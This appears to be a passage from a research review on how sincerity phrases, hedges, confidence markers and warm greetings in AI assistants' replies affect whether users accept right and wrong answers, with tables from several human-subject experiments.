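| 2 | 198 Dutch students | iPhone | "I don't want to be difficult, but" or "I still think it's great, but" (in Dutch) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 48 US students | Drinks cooler | "Don't get me wrong" | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 68 Americans online | Television | "I've got to be honest, though" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 125 US students | Luxury watch | "I don't want to be mean, but" | Not measured | Not measured |

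The second experiment measured credibility by ratings of how discerning the speaker seemed, and likability by ratings of how warm. The figures for the fourth experiment exclude participants whom the researchers had told to be suspicious.

Some of the credibility came from mentioning a flaw. In the second experiment, participants rated a friend who only praised the phone 3.3 out of 7 for discernment. The rating was 4.4 when the friend added that it was not much good for making calls, and 5.4 when a softening phrase came before the criticism. Participants also said they would be more likely to ask the friend for advice when the criticism was softened than when it was not (4.8 against 4.3). Longer reviews being more impressive cannot explain the phrase's effect in the third experiment, because the version with the phrase was shorter (73 words against 84).

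Despite the paper's title, only the fourth experiment tested a claim of honesty. Participants read a review that praised a television's price and picture, then complained that fast movement looked blurry and that external speakers couldn't be connected. They rated the reviewer's credibility 5.2 out of 7 when "I've got to be honest, though" preceded the complaints, and 4.4 when it was left out. The likability ratings were 5.7 and 4.4. Only about 16 people read each version. The paper reports the credibility result as p < .01, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the phrase had no effect. But the reported test statistic, t(30) = 2.04, corresponds to about 5%, which is borderline.

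The other half of the participants in that experiment first read a prompt asking whether the reviewer might have an ulterior motive. Among them, the phrase made no difference to likability (5.0 against 4.9). They still rated credibility somewhat higher with the phrase (5.2 against 4.6). That difference was not significant on its own, but it was not significantly smaller than the first group's, and the effect on credibility was significant across both groups combined. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people recognise the phrase as politeness and can correct for that, but are less aware that it also makes the speaker more believable. With so few participants, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

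Only the fifth experiment measured something close to a decision. Participants read a description of a watch and a review that praised its colour and finish but mentioned that the band could pinch. They said they would pay $94.67 on average, but $135.58, or 43% more, when "I don't want to be mean, but" came before the criticism. Nobody bought a watch, so this measures an intention. Participants also rated the brand as more sincere when the review included the phrase (2.9 against 2.4), but no more competent.

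People offered more when the criticism came with the phrase. If the phrase had simply made them believe the criticism, they would have taken the pinching band more seriously and offered less. Hamilton and colleagues had predicted the higher offers, reasoning that such phrases make the speaker seem somewhat fond of the product and so soften the criticism. An assistant that writes "I'll be honest, this essay is weak" might likewise seem more credible but leave the student less worried about the essay, which would be under-reliance.

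The experiments provide little evidence about over-reliance. The speakers were human, and the phrases always introduced a drawback. Participants couldn't know whether the television's picture really blurred, and the researchers didn't vary whether the reviews were accurate. So the results show how a softening phrase affects people's opinion of a critic, but not whether it stops them from noticing that the critic is wrong.

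### When added words make a speaker less believable

Other personal touches can have the opposite effect. König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, asked 270 German students to read an exchange on an online health forum. A woman asked about combining brain scans with artificial intelligence to diagnose illness, and a man explained the technology and described a study. One version of his answer added nine expressions of enthusiasm, such as "I think this result is simply groundbreaking!", but was otherwise the same. He introduced himself to half the students as a university scientist and to the other half as a lobbyist for the imaging industry.

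König and Jucks expected the enthusiasm to help him, but it did the reverse.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Neutral answer | Enthusiastic answer | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the information | 5.11 | 4.48 | −0.6 |
| Expertise of the author | 5.44 | 4.90 | −0.5 |
| Manipulativeness of the author | 2.70 | 3.85 | +1.0 |

Enthusiasm lowered the students' ratings of the scientist's integrity from 4.79 to 4.28 and of his benevolence from 4.50 to 3.93, but barely changed the lobbyist's ratings. The students may have expected salesmanship from a lobbyist and been surprised to find it in a scientist. The results generally fit the idea that people discount wording once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade.

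The experiment is only indirect evidence about "honestly", because it tested enthusiasm rather than claims of candour. The post also contained nine outbursts, and 93% of the students correctly remembered the author's style afterwards, whereas a single "honestly" might go unnoticed. The experiment is more relevant to an assistant that uses such words repeatedly in every reply. The reviewers' softening phrases came before criticism, whereas the forum author praised his own subject. A phrase may help when it seems to go against the speaker's interest, but hurt when it promotes the speaker's message.

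Research on boasting supports this. In *Knowing Thyself*, Wald (2023) reports ten studies of what she calls credibility disclaimers, such as "I'm not that smart, but…" and "I know this may seem hard to believe, but…". Wald, Chaudhry and Risen (2023) explain in *The Credibility Dilemma* that participants first formed an impression of someone's abilities, for example from a poor maths result or a weak CV, and that person then boasted with or without a disclaimer. When the first impression was bad, the disclaimer made the boast more believable and improved participants' opinion of the speaker. It didn't help, and sometimes backfired, when the speaker already seemed capable.

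Wald's explanation is that a disclaimer reminds listeners why they might doubt the speaker, and they assume that only someone sincere would take that risk. They also give the speaker credit for self-awareness. A capable person who says "I'm not that smart, but…" takes no such risk, and seems either out of touch or falsely modest. In a pilot study, Wald asked 100 people to imagine applying for a job with weak qualifications and to write an email about an accomplishment. In their emails, 68% acknowledged the weakness, while 31% did not, many of them because they feared drawing attention to it. Wald cites earlier work by El-Alayli and colleagues that gives this fear some support. In that work, disclaimers such as "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but…" could make listeners more inclined to hear arrogance in what followed.

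These studies are more useful here than most because they measure believability, which is closer to acceptance than likability is. If the pattern carried over to assistants, "I know this may seem hard to believe, but it's Venezuela" would work best on users who thought poorly of the assistant and would do little for those who already trusted it. That would be unfortunate, because the doubters are the users most likely to check the answer and find the mistake. But the pattern may not extend to "honestly", because Wald attributes a disclaimer's effect to its admission of a weakness, and "honestly" doesn't admit one.

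### What people say about the phrases

When asked directly, people tend to say that claims of honesty make them suspicious. PRmoment's *Top 10 phrases to avoid* describes an Academy of Executive Coaching online survey of 500 office workers about the language of politicians and business leaders. "If I'm honest" ranked first among phrases that cause distrust, "The honest truth is" fourth and "In all honesty" tenth. The same view appears in the Wall Street Journal headline *Why Verbal Tee-Ups Like 'To Be Honest' Often Signal Insincerity*. Seliger's reply to that article, *What we signal when we speak*, defends the phrases as a tactful warning that the listener won't like what comes next.

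A poll like this is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Respondents judge a phrase in isolation, whereas in conversation they would be attending to the message and might not notice the phrase. Singling the phrase out also encourages suspicion, much as the prompt about ulterior motives did in the television experiment. Yet even there, contrary to what the poll would suggest, readers given that prompt rated the reviewer who claimed to be honest slightly more credible than the one who didn't.

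The poll's published list gives only a ranking, so the top phrase might have bothered most respondents or a small minority. "In terms of" came seventh, although it makes no claim to sincerity, which suggests that people were partly naming clichés that annoy them. The questions were also about politicians and business leaders, whose motives people have particular reasons to doubt. Someone who distrusts "if I'm honest" from a minister may not mind it from a friend, or from an AI assistant helping with a spreadsheet.

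A poll can show that a phrase irritates people, but not whether it changes what they do. The irritation alone may be reason enough for a developer to drop the phrase.

### The missing experiment on AI answers

A limited search found no experiment that added a phrase such as "honestly" or "I'll be honest" to an AI assistant's answers, or removed one, and measured how often users accepted right and wrong answers. Such an experiment may still exist, but the question has attracted less research than others that are just as easy to test. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, describes a large experiment that separated the effects of explanations, cited sources and inconsistencies in an AI's answers. The same method would work for sincerity markers.

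Biswas and Lin coded eleven features of assistants' replies in real conversations, including expressions of confidence and uncertainty, disclaimers and refusals, but had no separate category for claims of candour. The closest experiments on AI are about apologies. The review *AI Apology* (2024) cites work by Mahmood and colleagues in which a sincere apology made an AI agent seem more likable and intelligent and left users more satisfied. But users already know about the mistake when they receive an apology, so these results can't show whether sincere wording hides mistakes they haven't found.

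Users learned what "I'll be honest" means from other people, so they probably read it in much the same way when an assistant says it, as a sign that something unwelcome is coming. Hamilton and colleagues think that people react to such phrases out of habit and without much reflection. If so, an assistant that uses one before criticism may well seem more likable and credible than one that doesn't, at least the first few times. This prediction about trust is the best supported.

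It is less clear that users will give an assistant the credit they give a person for speaking up. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the gain in credibility to the social risk of criticism, since a reviewer who risks seeming unkind must think the point worth making. An assistant has no friendships to lose, so its frankness shouldn't impress users who keep this in mind, though it may still impress those who react out of habit.

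People also differ in how far they attribute intentions to an AI. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) recorded brain activity while people read ironic remarks they believed came from an AI. It concludes that people only partly attribute intentions to an AI. The response to the irony was also weaker among those who considered the AI more sincere. "Honestly" is a claim of sincerity, so its effect may also vary with how far users attribute intentions to the AI. An average taken from human speakers could therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the users who do this most or least.

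The human experiments didn't test plain factual answers. In the reviews, the phrase came before a complaint, and in Wald's studies the disclaimer came before a boast. "Honestly, it's Venezuela" is neither bad news nor self-praise. We can't even say whether the phrase would make users more or less likely to accept the wrong answer, because the softened reviews and the enthusiastic forum posts suggest opposite effects, and both involve different phrases.

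An experiment to settle whether "honestly" makes users over-rely on an AI should include some questions on which they already have a view. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports four experiments, arguing for the truth made an AI more persuasive only when the people it talked to were already confident of the right answer. An AI that had always been wrong persuaded participants as well as one that had always been right, unless they learned the correct answers as they went along. If users can't tell a wrong AI from a right one when both use plain wording, a test can't show whether "honestly" makes them worse at telling the difference.

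The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose that users accept 60% of wrong answers in plain wording and 65% when "honestly" comes first. Researchers would need about 1,500 judgments of wrong answers for each wording, each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the phrase raised acceptance to 70%, they would need about 350. The television experiment had only about 16 readers for each version of the review, so repeating it with an AI as the reviewer would not reliably detect effects of this size. The study should also place the phrase before criticism for some users and before neutral facts for others, since evidence from human speakers suggests that it may help in one position and annoy people in the other.

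## Confident and hesitant wording

Researchers have tested confident and hesitant wording far more than claims of candour, often using answers from real language models. An assistant can express confidence ("It's definitely Venezuela"), express doubt ("I'm not sure, but I think it's Venezuela") or just give the answer ("It's Venezuela"). The first two are the easiest to compare, but a style rule seldom changes one into the other.

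| Style rule | Reply without the rule | Reply with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out confidence markers | It's definitely Venezuela. | It's Venezuela. |
| Express doubt when unsure | It's Venezuela. | I'm not sure, but I think it's Venezuela. |

Both rules compare plain answers with another kind, so a test of either must include plain answers. Sah and colleagues compared confident and unconfident advisers without including plain answers, so their study did not test either rule.

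### Plain answers and confident ones

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared confident, hedged and plain wording in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), before their REL-A.I. experiments. In the same kind of trivia game, 25 participants each responded to 106 questions about capital cities, seeing only the opening of the AI's reply. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or contained a confidence marker, such as "I'm certain it's", but only about 10% of the time when it contained a hedge.

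On these figures, banning "definitely" would barely change how much users rely on a reply, whereas adding hedges would change it a great deal. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely more on plain answers than on confident ones. That would fit Grice's suggestion that an unnecessary assurance can raise doubt.

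The comparison was a weak test of whether confidence markers increase reliance, though. Reliance on plain answers was already so high that a marker had little room to raise it. The researchers also picked capitals that few people know, so participants had no opinion for a confident phrase to overcome. Someone who half remembers that the answer is Colombia might reject "It's Venezuela" but accept "It's definitely Venezuela". As in REL-A.I., the answers were hidden, so the researchers couldn't measure discrimination either.

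Three more groups of 25 played a version with feedback. In each of 50 rounds, they saw the AI's full answer, decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would have scored zero.

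For one group, confidence markers always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. For the other two groups, five of the first 20 answers broke this pattern, and the last 30 followed it.

| How the AI used its wording | Good choices in the early rounds that included the exceptions | Good choices in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded confident | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

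The group that saw consistently reliable wording made good choices 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, its members relied on 99% of confident answers and about 1% of hedged ones. Here the hedges greatly helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had made the hedges a perfect guide to accuracy and participants had little other information.

The group shown confident wrong answers relied on them 73% of the time, and its choices never fully recovered. It also relied on 9% of hedged answers, versus 3% in the comparison group, even though every hedged answer it saw was wrong. REL-A.I. (Zhou and colleagues) likewise found that a system's earlier confidence changes how people read its later statements. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who weren't trying. Ordinary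 users also rarely learn immediately whether an answer was correct.

### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on complete answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer from memory. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could check the answers by following the links in them or searching the web.

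Kim and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". In the second, half of the answers began instead with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, the hedge was impersonal instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers. The rest of each answer was the same in every version. The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong.

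| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct | Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers (104 people) | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges (92) | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges (94) | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI (114) | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

The group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the plain group on all three measures, while the group that saw impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any. People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

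An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who answers correctly when the AI is wrong must have rejected the AI's answer. People's accuracy in each case therefore gives the rates at which they accepted right answers (H) and wrong answers (F), which can be used to calculate discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c).

| Answers seen | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
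|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, hedging an answer mainly made people more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the first-person hedge as without it, but the impersonal hedge appears to have made them worse at this. The estimates of this ability (d′) are based on four right and four wrong answers, so small differences mean little.

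The first-person hedge looks better when the groups are compared. People in that group accepted 56% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67% in the plain group, and they accepted right answers at least as often. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them more cautious about the others. The impersonal group showed no such caution, accepting 67% of unhedged wrong answers, the same rate as the plain group.

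The first-person wording worked better overall, although the impersonal hedge had a larger effect on the answer that contained it. This may be because participants interpreted the two hedges differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources (51.5% against 41.3%). Someone who blames the system has reason to doubt all its answers, not just the hedged one. Kim and colleagues point instead to earlier findings that first-person messages engage people more. However, the advantage may not be real, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, only in their willingness to use the system.

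Hedges that appear at random can still help people find mistakes if they prompt checking, even though they don't indicate which answers are wrong. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. In the first-person group, a hedge reduced acceptance of right answers by 3.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.4. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, such a hedge helps only when the assistant is right less than about 74% of the time. The impersonal hedge reduced acceptance of right answers by 11.7 points and of wrong answers by 15.2, which puts its threshold at about 57%. These thresholds are rough, but they show why a result from an AI that was right half the time doesn't justify adding hedges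 throughout the replies of a much more accurate one.

No group in the experiment saw "definitely" or "I'm certain", so the experiment is relevant to a rule that adds hedges but gives no direct evidence about a rule that removes confidence markers.

### What users think a model knows

Hedges would be more useful if assistants put them on the answers most likely to be wrong. Language models provide some of the information needed to do this. They assign probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these to calculate the probability a model assigns to its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this probability with how likely users thought the answer was to be correct.

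Across two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual plain, assured style: "The answer is [A] Velocity. This is because..."

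The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the two bell curves described earlier apply, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 and an AUC of 0.59 to about 0.3. The models' ordinary wording thus left out most of the information in their internal probabilities. Users also greatly overestimated the models on the multiple-choice questions, which the models answered correctly only 55% and 50% of the time.

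In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and combined each wording with a long explanation, a short one or none. Users thought answers were more likely to be correct when the stated confidence was higher. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Length therefore worked much like a credibility-signaling phrase, and banning words such as "definitely" would not remove its effect.

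In the longer replies, wording is hard to separate from content, because a model that had to sound unsure often added reasons for doubt. In one physics answer, it warned that two carts that had stuck together might not be moving in the same direction. The replies without explanations, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", isolate the wording better. But the second experiment had no matching plain reply, such as "The answer is A", for comparison, so it can't show whether "I am sure" raised confidence.

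The researchers had spread the three wordings evenly across the questions, regardless of the model's confidence. They then simulated an assistant that hedges when it should by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, users' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and their AUC was higher than in the first experiment for all three models. Hedges that matched the model's confidence thus improved discrimination, which randomly placed hedges can't do by themselves.

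However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They chose the same option as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell which answers to doubt but didn't have better ones. A user with a search engine and some time might do better, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants did. No participant used the simulated assistant over many questions, so the results don't show how much people would gain from getting used to it.

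### Null and mixed results

Hesitant wording does not always reduce over-reliance. In a small 2026 experiment, students answered one multiple-choice question about a reading passage after an AI argued for a wrong option. Of the 49 who saw an assertive reply, 35% chose the AI's option and 45% chose the correct one. Of the 30 who saw a hesitant reply, with words such as "perhaps" and "might", 40% chose the AI's option and 30% chose the correct one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

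This result contradicts Kim and colleagues less than it seems to, because with so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a 17-percentage-point drop in acceptance of the wrong option to a 27-point rise when the AI hedged. Students saw only one question, and the AI always got it wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure whether hedging helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The result does raise the possibility that a hesitant reply persuades people by seeming modest, much as the mechanic who paused before answering seemed more honest when people suspected his motives.

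The strength of the hedge may matter too. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which people playing a word-guessing game trusted an AI more, and performed best, when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. This held whether or not the AI was accurate, so the higher trust does not show that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the result holds elsewhere, a mild hedge such as "I believe" could lead users to accept more wrong answers than a firmer statement would.

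Explaining the AI's uncertainty may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. Their ratings of how far they relied on the AI didn't differ significantly either. People in all three groups were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they seem to have responded to the level of certainty but gained nothing from the reasons for it. These results are self-reported and can miss changes in reliance.

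### Whether models' wording tracks their accuracy

This leaves open whether real assistants hedge in the right places. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions between June and November 2023. When the models weren't asked to express certainty, only about 5% of their answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt. When they were asked, most produced more confidence markers than hedges. Rathi and colleagues later asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models for such markers in five languages.

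A more recent test used the models' own wording. In May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026, *Wrong with Confidence*) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The table combines the results. Its rows come from different questions, so they don't show how accuracy has changed over time.

| Models | Asked to mark certainty? | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Share of hedged answers that were wrong |
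|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, 2023 | In nearly all prompts | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Yes | 15% | Slightly higher |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 39% | About the same |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 49% | About the same |
| Five open-weight models, 2026 | No | 40% (all answers without a hedge) | 64% |

In most of these tests, answers with a hedge were more likely to be wrong, but confident or plain answers were not reliably right. Among the wrong answers in the 2026 test, 24.7% contained a hedge, 73.2% were plain or only mildly qualified, and 2.1% sounded definite. Among the right answers, 11.1% contained a hedge. A user who accepted only the answers without a hedge would therefore accept 89% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

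The models also seldom signalled that they were guessing. Sadi and colleagues gave them a second version of each question with the key detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases and answered the rest. Their wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained a hedge 27.3% of the time, not significantly more than the 22.3% for wrong answers to the complete questions.

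The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Still, judging by these figures, words like "definitely" seem to be rare in short factual replies unless someone asks for them. If so, a rule against them would leave nearly all of the wrong answers unchanged.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) asked whether a given phrase at least reflects the same level of confidence each time a model uses it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions, and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question repeatedly and counted how often the other answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing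 a given phrase, such as "I think", to find the level of confidence it stands for.

These levels shifted with the subject. Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's phrases on one set of questions to predict its confidence on others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.11 for similar questions and 0.26 for a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases covered a narrow range of confidence, which left less room for error. A user who learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicated on one subject could misjudge it on another.

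Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across sets of questions, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Whether a model hedges is therefore a better guide to its confidence than which hedge it uses. Confidence here means only how consistently the model answers, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time would count as fully confident.

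People may also interpret a phrase differently from how the model uses it. According to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, but people understand it as about 65%. A user who read "likely" as 65% would doubt such answers more than necessary.

Training may explain why models hedge so little. Developers often train a model on human preferences between pairs of replies, using a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Zhou and colleagues tested one public reward model on answers about capital cities. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with confidence markers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones (5.02% against 4.47%), and so were confidence markers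 (2.95% against 2.72%). If this holds for newer models, preference training pushes assistants towards plain answers, which people in the capital-city experiment accepted about as readily as confident ones.

### When every answer carries a hedge

A developer could respond by having the assistant hedge every reply. The hedge would then lose its value as information. What a hedge tells the user depends on a ratio: how often it appears on wrong answers, divided by how often it appears on right ones. In probability terms,

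odds that a hedged answer is wrong = (odds that any answer is wrong) × (share of wrong answers with a hedge / share of right answers with a hedge)

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a ratio of about 2.2. About 14 of the 100 answers carry a hedge, and 36% of those are wrong, compared with 17% of the other 86. If the assistant hedged every answer, a hedged answer would have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the hedges wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check.

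With the points from the earlier adviser example, a user gains 10 for accepting a right answer, loses 10 for accepting a wrong one, and gains 4 for looking the answer up. If every answer has a hedge, the user should ignore the hedges and accept everything, for an average of 6 points. With the selective hedges, the user should look up the hedged answers and accept the rest, for an average of about 6.2. The gain is small because the hedges are only weakly related to errors. If they appeared on every wrong answer and no others, the average would be 8.8.

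Hedging every answer can still change what people do. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that students adopted fewer incorrect answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. But the effects on learning were mixed, and the researchers raise the problem of keeping students engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Because a constant hedge doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, any fall in over-reliance must come from students checking more or being more reluctant to accept answers in general. Reluctance alone would lead them to reject right answers too. A less wordy chatbot helped students detect logical errors, which fits the finding that long explanations raise confidence without improving judgment.

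If an AI hedges every answer, users may also come to see the hedge as a formality. A few participants in Kim and colleagues' study already thought the AI hedged to avoid responsibility or because its makers didn't want it to give medical advice. Someone who believes this has no reason to treat the hedge as a sign that a particular answer may be wrong.

A comparison between languages suggests that people discount hedges where hedging is routine. Rathi and colleagues found that 59% of the markers GPT-4o produced in Japanese were hedges, whereas in English about 96% of its answers contained a moderate or strong expression of certainty. This matches how Japanese speakers tend to write, with "I think" and "maybe" common in ordinary statements. Bilingual people then played the hidden-answer trivia game in both languages, and they were significantly more likely to rely on the AI after a hedge in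 Japanese than after one in English. This extra reliance largely cancelled out the benefit of the more frequent hedges, so Japanese users were no better protected from the model's mistakes.

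## Warm wording and models trained to be warm

"Great question!" tells the user nothing about whether the answer is Venezuela or Colombia. Even so, there are two separate reasons to worry about friendly assistants. Friendly words might make users less careful, so that they accept wrong answers they would otherwise have caught. Training a model to be friendly might also make its answers worse, so that users have more mistakes to catch. The two claims are easy to merge because either effect would leave users with more false beliefs:

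wrong answers accepted = wrong answers given × share of wrong answers that users accept

Warm wording could raise the over-reliance rate (F), the share of wrong answers that users accept, while training a model to be warm could make it give more wrong answers. Testing the effect of wording requires users, but the effect of training can be tested with just a set of questions with known answers. The remedies also differ, because deleting "Great question!" from a wrong answer doesn't correct it.

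### Greetings in a trivia game

In REL-A.I., Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play their hidden-answer trivia game with two AI agents. Each agent gave 30 replies, with the same mix of confident, moderate and hesitant openings, but one agent began a random half of its replies with a greeting. Afterwards, participants rated how warm, competent and humanlike each agent was. The table shows how the greetings changed reliance and ratings compared with the agent that never used them.

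| Greeting | Reliance | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +2.87% | +49% | +7% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +2.53% | +45% | +15% |
| "I can assist you with that." | +1.73% | +13% | +5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +1.13% | +34% | +10% |
| "I'm here to help." | +0.13% (not significant) | +26% | +3% |
| Average | +1.68% | +33% | +8% |

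The greetings made the agent seem much warmer, but they increased participants' reliance on it by fewer than two replies in every 100.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. This figure doesn't measure the effect of a greeting, because the researchers grouped participants by how much more competent the greeting agent had seemed to them than the other one, then compared reliance across the groups. They had randomly assigned the greetings but not the impressions, so some people may have relied on the agent because it seemed competent, while others may have rated it as competent because they had just relied on it during the game. The correlation between perceived competence and reliance was 0.96, but it is probably much lower for single users because averaging people into groups hides most of the differences between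 individuals.

Another REL-A.I. experiment shows that people can see a system as more competent without relying more on the same words from it. Fifty people received replies to the same 30 questions from two agents. One mixed confident openings with moderate ones, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", and the other mixed the moderate openings with hedges. Participants rated the confident agent as more competent (3.35 against 2.45 out of 5), and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with 39.8% for the hesitant one. Yet when replies began with a moderate opening, participants relied on the confident agent 52.4% of the time and the hesitant one 57.4%. "I'm pretty sure" sounds weaker from an agent that usually sounds certain than from one that usually hedges. If greetings work by contrast in the same way, they may affect reliance even less when an assistant opens every reply with one.

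The subject of the question affected reliance more than the greeting did. In the last of the three experiments, participants relied on confident openings 90.1% of the time for mathematics and 83.3% for law. They relied on hedges 14.6% of the time for mathematics and 7.3% for law. Both differences between mathematics and law are about four times the average effect of a greeting.

### Warm chatbots whose answers users can see

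Participants in *The Decision to Verify*, unlike those in REL-A.I., saw the chatbot's answers and could check them. Yazan and colleagues summarise the result as people agreeing more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, but their statistical models include more detail. The estimates below are changes in log odds, where 0 means no change and 0.7 means the odds of the behaviour roughly double.

| Behaviour | Effect of the warm chatbot | p-value |
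|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | +0.72 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | +0.66 | 0.057 |
| Choosing the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.347 |
| Choosing the correct answer, all questions | +0.18 | 0.225 |
| Sending the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.388 |
| Opening another AI source | +0.24 | 0.751 |
| Opening any other website | −0.59 | 0.502 |

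The effects on agreement with wrong and right answers are almost the same size. One falls just inside the usual 5% limit for statistical significance and the other just outside it, which is no evidence that they differ. For a user with a 60% chance of accepting a particular answer from the neutral chatbot, the models estimate a chance of just over 75% with the warm one if the answer is wrong and about 74% if it is right. The average effect across users would be somewhat smaller, because some accept or reject an answer whatever its tone. This pattern is consistent with a lower acceptance threshold, and nothing here suggests that warmth made users worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

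People agreed more with wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate, which is possible because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. If warm wording led that person to agree with the chatbot instead, their accuracy would not change.

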